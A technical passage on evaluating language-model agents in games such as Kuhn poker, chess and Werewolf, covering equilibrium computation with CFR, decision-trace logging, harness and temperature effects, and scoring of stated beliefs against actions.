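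The computed strategies are nearly exact. The least accurate is for Liar's Dice, where a perfect opponent could gain 0.013% of the largest payoff. In Kuhn poker, the opponent could gain 0.0044% of two chips, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a chip per hand.

With a standard this precise, an evaluator can calculate how much expected payoff an agent loses through a single bad action, such as folding a king in Kuhn poker. The evaluator can also compare the agent's action frequencies over many hands with the correct ones, and its stated beliefs with the equilibrium posterior.

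A game can, however, be too small to test whether an agent uses what it knows. In every case that Kingston and colleagues could check on the 2 × 2 Dark Hex board, the computed strategy favoured the same move whenever the same moves were legal. An agent could therefore match that strategy while ignoring everything it had learned about the board. A larger board is harder to solve, and the 3 × 3 board is a known win for the first player. It makes sense to solve a game before testing any agent on it, and to check that the right action depends on what the player knows.

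### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Kingston and colleagues computed their equilibria with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. In CFR, a program plays the game against itself many times, and after each pass it shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better.

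Regret has a slightly different meaning here. An action's regret is how much better that action would have done than what the player did, and it is negative if the action would have done worse.

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, start with rock-paper-scissors. A player chooses rock against paper and scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player now chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, which gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player then chooses scissors and the opponent chooses rock. The new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. This rule is regret matching:

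σ<sup>T+1</sup>(I, a) = R<sup>+</sup>(I, a) ÷ Σ<sub>b</sub> R<sup>+</sup>(I, b)

Here σ<sup>T+1</sup>(I, a) is the probability of choosing action a at information set I in the next iteration. R<sup>+</sup>(I, a) is the action's total regret so far, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum runs over all legal actions b. If no action has a positive total, the player chooses each legal action with equal probability.

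A poker hand involves several decisions in a row, so CFR applies regret matching separately at each information set. At the start, every action is equally likely. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. For each action at an information set, compute the average result if the player takes that action and both players follow their current strategies afterwards.
2. Subtract the average result of the player's current strategy at that information set.
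3. Multiply the difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions would lead there. The player's own earlier choices don't count, so the program keeps improving its play even in situations it currently avoids. This is the "counterfactual" part.
4. Add the result to the action's total regret, and use regret matching to set the next strategy.

In Kuhn poker, a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet must call or fold. The deals jack–queen and king–queen each have a probability of 1/6, and in the first iteration the first player bets half the time with either card, so each case has a weight of 1/12. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for a weighted value of 0. Folding loses 1 chip in both cases, for a weighted value of −1/6. The current strategy calls half the time and folds half the time, so its weighted value is −1/12. Calling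 has a regret of +1/12 and folding has a regret of −1/12, so in the second iteration the player always calls a bet with the queen.

Always calling with a queen is an overreaction, since in equilibrium the second player calls with it only one time in three. The first player also overreacts. If both players update at the same time, the first player's probability of betting with a jack rises from 1/2 to 1, then drops to 3/8 because the second player now always calls with a queen.

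The strategies can keep changing in response to each other like this, so CFR returns the average strategy over all the iterations instead of the last one. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that if each player's average regret over the whole run is below ε, the two average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. This is because if the opponent's average strategy had a large weakness, some fixed strategy would have earned much more over the run than the player did, so the player's regret would be large. Regret matching makes the average regret shrink towards zero, at worst in proportion to 1/√T after T iterations, so no large weakness can remain.

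Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, made the method more than ten times faster in tests on simple poker games. CFR+ differs from the original in three ways:

- It resets negative totals to zero after each iteration. In the Kuhn example, folding the queen has a total regret of −5/12 after two iterations of ordinary CFR, and must earn all of that back before the player folds again. In CFR+ its total would be 0, so the player could start folding as soon as folding became the better action.
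- The two players update in turn.
- Later iterations count more in the average. In the usual version, iteration 100 has 100 times the weight of iteration 1.

According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), researchers used CFR+ to solve limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed.

Tammelin found that the last strategy in CFR+ usually came close to an equilibrium without averaging, but this isn't guaranteed. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) notes that the last strategy sometimes beats the average in practice but may fail to converge even in rock-paper-scissors. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that the last strategy of a newer variant does converge in zero-sum games where each player makes a single choice. For poker, the average is still the safer reference, and Kingston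 and colleagues use it.

CFR+ is no longer the fastest method. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrote CFR+ step by step and produced a variant that reached much lower exploitability in three-player Kuhn poker than the established methods. For an evaluator using a small game, speed matters less than measuring the final strategy's exploitability before judging agents against it.

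### A strong program's approximation

For full-size poker, researchers have often solved a simplified version. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands in limit hold'em, which cut the game from about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states to 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>. After two billion iterations, the best possible opponent in the simplified game could win an average of only 0.0022 small bets per hand against their strategy, compared with 0.75 against a player who always folds. In the full game, an opponent who noticed differences between hands that the program treated as identical might have won much more, and at the time nobody could compute how much.

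GTO Wizard AI works out its strategy during play instead of storing a solution to a simplified game. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero. They base this judgement on its strong results, because the game is too large for anyone to compute the best response to its strategy.

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poker mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action an equilibrium player would never take and that loses chips on average against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an action more or less often than an equilibrium player would, when that action is part of equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors only frequency mistakes are possible, because every action has an average payoff of zero against an equilibrium player.

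An agent's winnings against GTO Wizard AI don't reveal frequency mistakes, but an evaluator can find them by comparing what the agent and the program do with each possible starting hand. When the small blind raised, for example, GPT-5.3 reraised with only the very best hands and called with almost everything else. Each reraise may have been correct, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would know to fold when GPT-5.3 reraised.

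This standard is good enough to identify large errors. If the program estimates that a call is worth five big blinds more than a fold, its own inaccuracy probably doesn't explain the gap. The evaluator should treat two actions as equal when their estimated values differ by a hundredth of a big blind.

### A chess engine's evaluation

Good play in chess doesn't require randomness, so an evaluator can call a single move a mistake. The usual standard is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. It scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

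Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to find where in a chess game language models lose. They converted its scores into winning probabilities, put games of different lengths on a common scale, and averaged the results for each model. The models were roughly level in the opening and separated in the middle of the game. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gradually gained an advantage, while DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude 4.5 models steadily lost ground. Weaker models therefore mostly need better middlegame play, which a developer could not learn from a win rate.

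The averaged curves don't show whether the weaker models made many small errors or one disastrous move per game, though. If the disastrous move came at a different point in each game, the average would decline just as smoothly. To tell the two patterns apart, the evaluator needs the change in winning probability after each of the model's own moves.

An engine's evaluation also assumes strong play from then on. A position that Stockfish would certainly win may be far from decided between two language models. Likewise, a risky trap that would be a mistake against Stockfish can be a good choice against an opponent who will probably fall into it.

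### Rules of thumb

When no engine or equilibrium is available, an evaluator can use a rule such as comparing the chance of winning with the pot odds. The rule needs little computation and is easy to compare with an agent's stated reasons, but it is only as good as the estimated chance of winning.

A simple scoring rule can count good play as a mistake. In Kuhn poker, a player at equilibrium who holds the queen and faces a bet folds two times in three, because the bet is evidence that the opponent holds the king. A rule that treated the opponent's card as random would count every such fold as a mistake, since the queen would win half the time and the pot odds require only 25%.

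Pot odds also leave out later bets, and they don't apply to bluffs, which make money when the opponent folds. The rule can safely identify a bad call only when no further betting is possible and the call would lose money against any plausible set of opposing hands, as when a player calls with a jack in Kuhn poker.

### Rules and budgets

The weakest standard uses only facts that the game program records, such as whether a move was legal. It reveals little about strategy, but it is exact and works even in games that nobody can solve. It can detect GPT-5.3's misread suits, for example, because the log shows which cards the model held. In games with hidden roles, the log also shows who was lying.

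Game Arena's chess harness doesn't list the legal moves, and it gives a model three more attempts after an illegal move. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten. A common error was leaving the king in check.

*Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models without using an equilibrium as the standard of good play. Twelve models played 4,320 rounds across a tower-defence game, a card battle and a turn-based fight between characters with different elements. In each round, a model writes a plan within a fixed budget, a simulator plays it against the opponent's plan, and the model sees the result and may revise. The researchers measured planning by the win rate in the first round and its trend over five rounds. They measured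 revision by how often a model changed its plan after a bad result and how often the change helped. They measured budget use by the share of plans that exceeded the budget.

The trend in the planning results reveals changes that first-round win rates miss. DeepSeek-R1 won 75% of its first rounds and then declined, while o3 and o3-mini started at 58.3% and improved.

Budget use was the factor most strongly correlated with winning. The correlation between a model's share of over-budget plans and its win rate was −0.95, partly because a model that breaks a rule forfeits. Qwen-Plus went over budget about half the time and won 25.6% of its matches. If it lost a round for each over-budget plan, it won roughly half of the rounds in which it stayed within budget, so its main problem may have been arithmetic rather than strategy.

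The revision measure is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues use the term "over-correction risk rate" for the share of bad results followed by a new plan, but changing a losing plan is often sensible. Without a standard for judging the plans, the evaluator can't tell which changes were excessive. The most successful model, o3-mini, revised least often (24.5% of the time in the results table, though the text gives 49.3%), and 78.6% of its revisions helped. But Qwen-Max also revised less often than most models, and only 16.9% of its revisions helped, the lowest share. Across the twelve models, the correlation between revising and winning was −0.47, which could easily be due to chance.

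### More than one equilibrium

A game may have many equilibria, and a solver returns only one. In Kuhn poker, Murgoci and colleagues use the equilibrium with α = 1/3 as their reference, in which the first player bets every king. In the equilibrium with α = 0, the first player checks every king. An evaluator who measured agreement with the first strategy would mark each of those checks wrong, although both strategies are equilibria with the same average result.

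In Kuhn poker, the evaluator can test for the whole family of equilibria. A first player that bets 20% of its jacks and 60% of its kings and calls with 53% of its queens passes, because these rates fit α = 0.2. In larger games, nobody has a complete list of equilibria, so scoring the value an action loses is safer than scoring its distance from the reference. Kingston and colleagues caution that their distances measure "deviation from a reference" and not lost value.

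The correct beliefs also depend on which equilibrium is being played. Suppose the second player holds a queen and the first player checks. At α = 0, the first player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. At α = 1/3, the first player would always have bet with a king, so they must hold the jack. An agent that reports a 50% chance of a king is therefore correct at α = 0, but at α = 1/3 the correct probability is zero.

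### Opponents who play badly

An equilibrium standard also penalises agents for exploiting a weak opponent. Kingston and colleagues include an opponent that bets at every opportunity. In Kuhn poker, this opponent's bets carry no information about its card, so a second player holding the queen should put the chance that it has the jack at 50%. Calling then earns an average of (1/2 × 3) − (1/2 × 1) = 1 chip more than folding, so the player should always call. In equilibrium, the player would call only a third of the time and put the chance of a jack at 25%. An agent that understood this opponent perfectly would therefore score badly against the equilibrium standard on both its action and its belief.

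When the opponent is a program with a known strategy, the evaluator can compute the best response to that strategy and use it as a second standard. But an agent can't exploit a habit it has had no chance to observe, so equilibrium play is reasonable in the first hand against an opponent unfamiliar to the agent. The best response becomes the fairer standard as the agent sees more of the opponent's play.

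The prompt should state the agent's goal. In its poker prompt, Game Arena tells models to maximise their expected winnings, to play an equilibrium strategy by default, and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that a model without such instructions might reasonably play cautiously to protect its chips. A departure from equilibrium may comply with this prompt, so the evaluator has to check whether the opponent's earlier play justified it.

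### Famous games

Language models are trained on a lot of text about chess and poker, so a good move may come from memory. In Game Arena, the models overwhelmingly chose the Sicilian Defence, one of the most heavily analysed openings. Among the weaker models that made many illegal moves, only 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because the models had memorised openings.

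In another version of the test, each game began from one of 20 popular two-move openings. The rankings hardly changed, so they don't depend on the models' favourite opening. This is weak evidence against memorisation in general, because books and websites also cover popular openings well.

Small games are no safer, since Kuhn poker's solution was published in 1950. One remedy is to change the rules and solve the game again. Suppose each player antes two chips instead of one, and the bet stays at one chip. A first player who checks a jack now loses 2 chips. Bluffing with the jack loses 3 if the second player has a king or calls with a queen, and wins 2 if the second player folds a queen. To make bluffing and checking equally good on average, the second player must call with the queen 3/5 of the time, up from 1/3 in the original game. An agent that still called with the queen 1/3 of the time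 might be repeating the textbook answer. A larger deck also works, because *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* gives an exact equilibrium for any number of cards.

Yuan and colleagues redesigned their three games so that strategies for the popular originals would not carry over. They don't report how the models did on the originals, so the effect of the redesign is unknown. Evaluators can also generate new games automatically, as the GENSTRAT generator does. A new game is useful for studying how an agent reasons because it reduces the help the agent gets from memory, but there is no reason to exclude that help when measuring how well an agent plays chess.

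### What each game can test

| Game | Standard available | What it can test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Near-exact equilibrium | How often to bluff and call; beliefs about one hidden card | Widely published solution |
| Leduc poker | Near-exact equilibrium | Changing beliefs over two betting rounds; play in situations that the equilibrium avoids | Still far simpler than real poker |
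| Goofspiel, four cards | Near-exact equilibrium | Random choice when both players move at once | No chance events, so players who never vary repeat the same game |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | Near-exact equilibrium | Changing beliefs over a series of claims | Many more situations to sample than in the other small games |
| Dark Hex, 2 × 2 | Near-exact equilibrium | Whether information is worth its cost | Agents can match the reference while ignoring the board |
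| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | Strong program's approximation; pot odds | Large betting errors; patterns across starting hands | Small errors are uncertain |
| Chess | Engine evaluation; legality | Planning; where an advantage is lost | Nothing is hidden; models remember openings |
| Games of Yuan and colleagues | Rules, budget and results | Keeping to a budget; revising after failure | No measure of how good a plan was |
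| Werewolf | The assigned roles | Lying and detecting lies | Computing an equilibrium is infeasible |

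## Recording decisions under fixed conditions

After choosing a game and a standard of play, the evaluator has to determine what to log at each decision and what to hold constant between decisions. The harness affects how an agent plays, so each score applies only to the model with the specific prompts, memory and settings used in the test.

### The contents of a decision trace

The table shows an invented agent's complete trace for the Kuhn poker decision in which the second player holds the queen and faces a bet.

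| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | The exact prompt: the agent acts second and holds the queen, the first player has bet 1 chip, and the pot holds 3 |
| Legal actions, in the order shown | Fold, call |
| Raw reply | The full text, unedited |
| Stated reason | "A bet usually means a king." |
| Action carried out | Fold |
| Retries and substitutions | None |
| Stated belief, from a separate question | Jack 40%, king 60% |
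| Reference policy | Fold 2/3, call 1/3 |
| Equilibrium posterior | Jack 25%, king 75% |
| Value of calling minus value of folding | 0 chips against an equilibrium opponent |
| Opponent's card, hidden from the agent | Jack |
| Opponent | Equilibrium program, α = 1/3 |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature 1, no memory |
| Harness | Version numbers of the prompts and parser |
| Seed | Deal 318 of seed 42 |

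Folding is no worse than calling against an equilibrium opponent. But an agent that reports a 40% chance that its opponent holds the jack should expect a call to earn (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 1) = 0.6 chips more than a fold, so this fold is inconsistent with the agent's reported belief. A log of only cards and bets would not show that inconsistency.

The evaluator can recompute the reference values later from the deal and the betting, but can't recover an unsaved prompt, reply or version number. Model versions can change during a study, as they did in the 27 days of data collection for *Poker Arena*. Kingston and colleagues avoided this problem by running open models at a fixed revision.

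The raw reply and the action carried out need separate fields because many harnesses alter moves. The poker set-up of Wang and colleagues changes an attempted check to a fold when the agent faces a bet, and an attempted raise to a call when the agent can't raise. Game Arena's poker harness checks or folds for a model after two illegal actions in a row. Without the raw reply, an evaluator would mistake some of these folds for cautious play.

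The observation field should include any hints given to the agent. Wang and colleagues gave their agents an estimated chance of winning, based on simulated deals in which the opponents' cards were random. This estimate ignores what an opponent's bet reveals about their cards, so an agent that called too often might just have been relying on it.

### Three logging systems

Kingston and colleagues record each decision in its own row, with the agent's stated belief beside the equilibrium posterior. Their first set of runs produced 2.4 million rows, about half of them decisions by language models. This format makes it easy to find every hand in which the agent held a queen and faced a bet, and to count how often it called.

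Wang and colleagues also log one record per decision, but the agent must complete part of it before the harness carries out its action. The agent writes a short explanation and fills in a form with its action, a few tags describing its view of the situation, and pointers to evidence such as the pot odds. The software then converts the tags to a standard vocabulary and marks any that are missing or malformed.

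Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use an event log for Werewolf, in which eight players exchange public and private messages. The program adds every message, vote and use of a special ability to the log and never changes earlier entries. Each entry lists who may see it, and the program sends each model only the entries it may see. An evaluator can therefore reconstruct what any player was entitled to know at any point, which is essential for telling a lie from an honest mistake.

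An event that a player is permitted to see may still be missing from the model's prompt. When a Werewolf history grows too long for a model, the harness cuts it to the most recent 75%, repeatedly if necessary. A player that contradicts an earlier message may therefore no longer have that message in its prompt. For this reason, an event log is most useful with a copy of each prompt as sent.

### Reason before or after the action

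If the agent explains itself before acting, it can't tailor the explanation to the result. But writing the explanation may change the action, since the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Asking for the explanation afterwards avoids this problem, but the agent may then justify whatever it did.

Even when a model writes its reason before its move, it may have already made the choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and measured which of four moves it would make if it had to answer immediately. Over 1,276 decisions, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly settled on a move in its written reasoning, its preference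 had almost always stopped changing earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

The early reasoning mattered. The eventual move had a probability of only 0.35 in the first tenth of the text, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess, and 0.92 in the last quarter. An evaluator who forbids reasoning to get a cleaner log may therefore be testing an agent that plays differently.

Developers of commercial models often return only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it. Practices differ between developers and change over time, so the evaluator should check each developer's current documentation and log whether the text is the full reasoning, a summary, or an explanation written as part of the answer. Provost and colleagues, for example, asked for an explanation of one or two sentences with each action. An explanation of that length can expose a misread card but doesn't show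 which alternatives the model considered.

### Belief in the same call or another

After the agent acts, Kingston and colleagues use a separate call to ask what it believes, so the question can't influence the action. This second call contains the same game state and memory but leaves out the action, so the agent can't adjust its stated belief to fit what it did. A single call would cost less, but the agent would see its first answer while writing its second and could make the two agree.

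Prompts for separate calls need to describe the game in the same way. Kingston and colleagues tell the agent in the belief prompt to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit, but they don't describe the opponent in the action prompt. An agent might therefore sensibly state one belief and act on another. The belief prompt also includes three-step instructions for updating probabilities, so the answers partly measure how well the agent follows instructions.

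*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also uses separate contexts and describes how they make it possible to check whether an agent's stated belief captures everything it knows about the hidden facts. If it does, the agent's action should provide no further information about those facts. Suppose an agent says "60% king" in 200 Kuhn hands, then folds half of them and calls the other half. If the opponent held the king in 75 of the 100 folded hands but only 45 of the 100 called hands, the agent's actions reflected information missing from its stated belief.

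### Free text or tags

Tags are easy to count and compare, while free text can reveal mistakes that nobody made a tag for. Provost and colleagues print one hand in which the shared cards included three fives. GPT-4 wrote that they showed "a five-of-a-kind" and that the hand would probably end in a draw. A form with boxes for hand strength and risk would have hidden the reason for the error. The format of Wang and colleagues includes both tags and free text, but it makes the prompt longer.

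### Listing the legal moves

Game Arena's chess harness requires the model to work out which moves are legal, while the GTO Wizard Benchmark lists the legal actions and the permitted range of bets. Listing legal actions is better for studying strategy, since errors about the rules don't obscure the model's strategic choices. A harness without the list tests whether the agent can keep track of the position.

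The order in which options are listed can change which one a model picks. Kingston and colleagues replayed the same hands with the options in reverse order, and the three open models they tested changed their action in 21% (Qwen), 27% (OLMo) and 19% (Mistral) of decisions. When they repeated the run in the original order, about 1% or less changed. Among the games with more than a dozen decisions to compare, the effect was largest in Liar's Dice, which has a long list of possible claims. Reversing that list changed 84% of OLMo's decisions and 93% of Mistral's.

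Labels can matter too. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models gave too much probability to the action labelled A, even after the researchers switched the order of the actions. The labels hardly affected the accuracy of the models' beliefs. Randomising the order and labels keeps such habits from consistently favouring one action, provided the trace records what the agent saw.

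### Memory

An agent with no memory of earlier hands sees the same few prompts repeatedly, so the evaluator can measure precisely how often it takes each action. But the agent can't learn an opponent's habits. A full transcript lets it do so, as in Game Arena, where models see up to 99 earlier hands. Each decision then has a different history, so the evaluator has few exact repeats to compare. A summary is shorter, but an agent that writes its own may play badly because it took poor notes.

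Adding memory also makes the prompt longer, which could change an agent's play regardless of what the extra text says. Kingston and colleagues suggest a control, which they haven't yet run, where the prompt contains the same amount of extra text but no history. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether a change in play comes from the agent's use of the earlier hands or from the longer prompt.

### Fixed or adapting opponents

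Agents that play against a fixed program all face the same opposition. Wang and colleagues seat the language models with five rule-based players whose styles are known, such as one that calls often and rarely raises. They can then check whether an agent correctly identifies which players are aggressive. Opponents that adapt are more realistic, but they respond differently to each agent, so two agents soon face different problems.

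### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how often a model chooses something other than its most likely next token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. At T = 0, the model always chooses the most likely token.

Suppose a model answers in one word when asked whether to call a bet with a queen in Kuhn poker. At temperature T = 1, it calls 1/3 of the time and folds 2/3 of the time, as the equilibrium requires. At T = 0.2, the odds of calling become (1/3)<sup>5</sup> to (2/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 to 32, so it calls about 3% of the time. At T = 0, it never calls, and an opponent could exploit it by bluffing with every jack. The same model can therefore look balanced or exploitable depending on the temperature the evaluator chose.

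A low temperature makes runs easier to repeat, and Wang and colleagues use 0.2. Kingston and colleagues used 0, then repeated everything at 0.2 and found far fewer cases in which an agent ignored the state of the game. Testing at two temperatures shows whether a finding depends on the setting, but commercial models don't always let researchers choose the temperature. Li and colleagues ran PokerSkill, their program of expert poker rules, at 1.0 because the interfaces for extended reasoning required it. Game Arena uses each provider's default.

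### PokerSkill

PokerSkill shows how much a harness can change an agent's play without further training. Its program describes the cards and betting to the model. Before the shared cards appear, the model also gets a table of recommended actions for its situation. After that, it gets advice from a library covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand.

The program narrows the options with one budget for attack and another for defence. In an ordinary pot, a player who has paired the highest shared card and holds the best side card starts with 3 points for attack and 4 for defence. If two of the shared cards match, both budgets fall by half a point. Each earlier bet uses up points according to its size relative to the pot, and when a budget runs out, the program usually removes betting or calling from the options.

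Each result in the table is luck-adjusted and covers at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 with an ordinary prompt come from Provost and colleagues.

| Agent | Ordinary prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules without a language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

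Changing the harness improved every model by more than 7.2 bb/100, the gap between the best and worst models under the ordinary prompt. The evidence is weakest for Claude Opus 4.7. Li and colleagues call the ± figures standard errors in one place and 95% intervals in another. If they are standard errors, Opus's gain of 8.3 bb/100 has a standard error of 7.0 and could easily be due to chance. The other two models' gains would still be more than twice their standard errors.

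When the harness offers only some of the legal actions, an agent that never takes a terrible action may never have had the chance to take one. The decision trace therefore needs one field for the actions the rules allow and another for the actions the harness offered, and a score for avoiding bad actions should count only bad actions the agent could have chosen.

Li and colleagues tested only the complete system, the ordinary prompt and the rules alone. An evaluator could separate the effects of the card descriptions, the advice and the shortened list by switching each on and off independently, which makes eight conditions. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 a hand with PokerSkill, so 5,000 hands in each condition would cost roughly $12,000.

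A harness may also help some models more than others. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven non-game tasks, using five families of prompt format and 140,000 responses, and found that some models were much more sensitive to format than others. A ranking obtained with one harness may therefore not hold with another. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) offers a practical way to check this. It ran each of six models with a two-line prompt, a four-step procedure and a strict six-stage procedure.

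### Poker Arena

*Poker Arena* varies memory as an experimental condition. Seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands at one table, producing 9,115 logged actions. Within a hand, each model receives the betting and its own earlier reasoning. Between hands, it can rewrite a notebook of up to 16,000 characters. A third store can carry notes from one session to the next, but in the main tournament every session began with an empty notebook.

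A separate experiment compared an empty notebook with one containing a summary of an earlier tournament. Three models played ten sessions of ten hands in each condition, with the same deals in both.

| Model | Average chips per session, with summary | Average chips per session, empty notebook | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.09 |
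| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.10 |

*Poker Arena* concludes that memory helps some models and hurts others, but none of the differences reaches the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The design is sound, since it changes only the notebook and repeats the deals, but ten pairs of sessions are too few. If GPT-5.4's true gain were as large as the measured one, the experiment would need nearly 30 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

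The study gives each model nine ratings from 0 to 1. It calculates five from the model's actions alone and two by searching the model's reasoning for claims that a program can check. The other two are based partly on assessments by other language models. These ratings can help identify what to fix. For example, Kimi K2, which lost the most chips, scored only 0.36 for bet sizing and 0.26 for adjusting to its position at the table.

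Some of the ratings are based on very little evidence. Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, 0.83, based on six bluffs, four of which succeeded. One more failure would have lowered its score to 0.76. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether bluffs were intentional, although it is closely related to one of the players and the study's stated policy was to use a judge from an outside family.

The reference for bet sizing is also doubtful. Because the blinds rise, a starting stack is worth 100 big blinds in the first five hands of a session but only 10 in the last five. Good bet sizes differ greatly between the two, yet the study compares all of a model's bets of a given type with the same reference distribution.

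### Signs of a faulty setup

Many apparent failures in a log come from the setup. Kingston and colleagues tracked defects in the models' stated beliefs and found eight that occurred in at least one game. They traced four to their own scoring software, one to how they encoded the hidden information, and two to the models, and left one unexplained.

Frequent retries or substituted actions are the easiest warning to spot, since they mean that some decisions come from the harness. If the rate is high for one model, the parser may not recognise how that model writes its answers, which can also make the model's reasons and actions look inconsistent. Kingston and colleagues recorded no substituted actions. In PokerSkill, substitutions occurred in fewer than 0.1% of hands.

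A log can also contain thousands of copies of the same situation. In a game without chance events, a model at temperature 0 and an opponent that never varies may repeat one game indefinitely. This happened in 14 of Kingston and colleagues' 60 combinations of model, game and opponent. A thousand repeats of a game contain no more information than one, so evaluators should count distinct prompts as well as rows in the log.

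A prompt may lead a model to report impossible beliefs. In Leduc poker, the models sometimes gave a positive probability to a card rank the opponent couldn't hold, although the prompt told them to give it zero. The example answer in the prompt had three positive numbers, which may have encouraged the mistake.

In Kuhn poker, over a third of the beliefs that Qwen and Mistral stated matched the equilibrium posterior exactly, because before the opponent acts the correct answer is 50% for each remaining card. Exact matches can also mean that the reference values have leaked into the prompt, but that was not the cause here.

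A large change in behavior after a minor edit to the prompts is another warning. With an earlier version of Kingston and colleagues' prompts, OLMo varied its action with the situation in most of its Kuhn decisions, and Mistral never did. The pattern reversed with the later version. Someone who tested only one version might have described the difference as a lasting trait of the two models.

Before testing a language model, the evaluator should run simple programs with known behaviour through the same harness and scoring software. For example, an equilibrium program playing another in Kuhn poker should lose about 1/18 of a chip per hand when it acts first. Kingston and colleagues found a fault in their measure of adaptation this way. They ran a program that learns from its opponent against a player that always bets, and the program's winnings in Kuhn poker rose from 0.14 chips a hand in the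 first hundred hands to 0.34 afterwards. The measure showed little of this improvement because it compared the first thousand hands with the second thousand, and nearly all the learning happened early in the first thousand.

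## Scoring actions and stated beliefs

Suppose a language-model agent playing Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. It reports a 50% chance that the opponent has the king and a 50% chance of the jack, then folds. From this single trace, an evaluator can work out how accurate the belief was, whether the fold fits the belief, and how many chips the fold gave up.

The equilibrium posterior is 75% for the king and 25% for the jack. Kingston and colleagues measure the gap between two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance:

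TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ<sub>x</sub> |p(x) − q(x)|

Here the distance is ½ × (|0.50 − 0.75| + |0.50 − 0.25|) = 0.25, the probability the agent would have to move from the jack to the king to match the posterior. The distance is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs with no possibility in common. A common alternative, Kullback–Leibler divergence, can become infinite when a card has zero probability under one belief but not the other, so a single answer could make an average infinite.

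The agent folded even though, by its own stated belief, calling would earn 1 chip more than folding. When an equilibrium opponent bets, it holds a jack 25% of the time, which is exactly the break-even point for calling, so the fold has zero regret against that opponent. The agent made two errors that cancelled out. It didn't use the bet as evidence about the opponent's card, and then it didn't act on the overly optimistic estimate that resulted.

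The table compares this decision with three others. In each, the agent is the second player and faces a bet.

| Card held | Stated chance of a jack | Action | Belief error | Chips given up under the stated belief | Regret against equilibrium | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 50% | Fold | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | Inaccurate belief, and an action that doesn't follow from it |
| Queen | 50% | Call | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Inaccurate belief |
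| Queen | 25% | Fold | 0 | 0 | 0 | None visible in one decision |
| King | 100% | Fold | 0 | 3 | 3 | An action that doesn't follow from the belief |

Kingston and colleagues score each action as either consistent or inconsistent with the agent's stated belief, and count it as consistent if it is a best response to that belief. An agent that reports a 26% chance of a jack and folds is scored as inconsistent, just like one that reports 50% and folds, although the first gives up only 0.04 chips under its own belief. Reporting the chips given up, as in the table, would distinguish negligible inconsistencies from serious ones.

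### Mistakes of value and mistakes of frequency

Always folding the queen is a mistake of frequency, not of value. No single fold loses chips against an equilibrium opponent, but an opponent who bets every jack can exploit the habit to gain 1/6 of a chip per hand. The difference shows in the scores of four second players who follow the equilibrium except for the habit listed.

| Habit when facing a bet | Regret each time | Distance from the reference policy at that decision | Exploitability, chips per hand |
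|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with the queen one time in three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always folds the queen | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Always calls with the queen | 0 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Always folds the king | 3 | 1 | 0.94 |

The player who folds kings loses chips even to an opponent who never adapts. An opponent who notices can bet every hand and win the ante unless the player holds a queen and calls. The opponent then wins an average of 8/9 of a chip per hand instead of losing the usual 1/18, a gain of 17/18.

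Always calling with a queen is twice as far from the equilibrium frequencies as always folding, but it gives an opponent a smaller gain. Distance from the reference policy therefore ranks the two habits in the wrong order. An evaluator can use distance to find unusual behaviour, but needs regret or exploitability to measure how much it matters.

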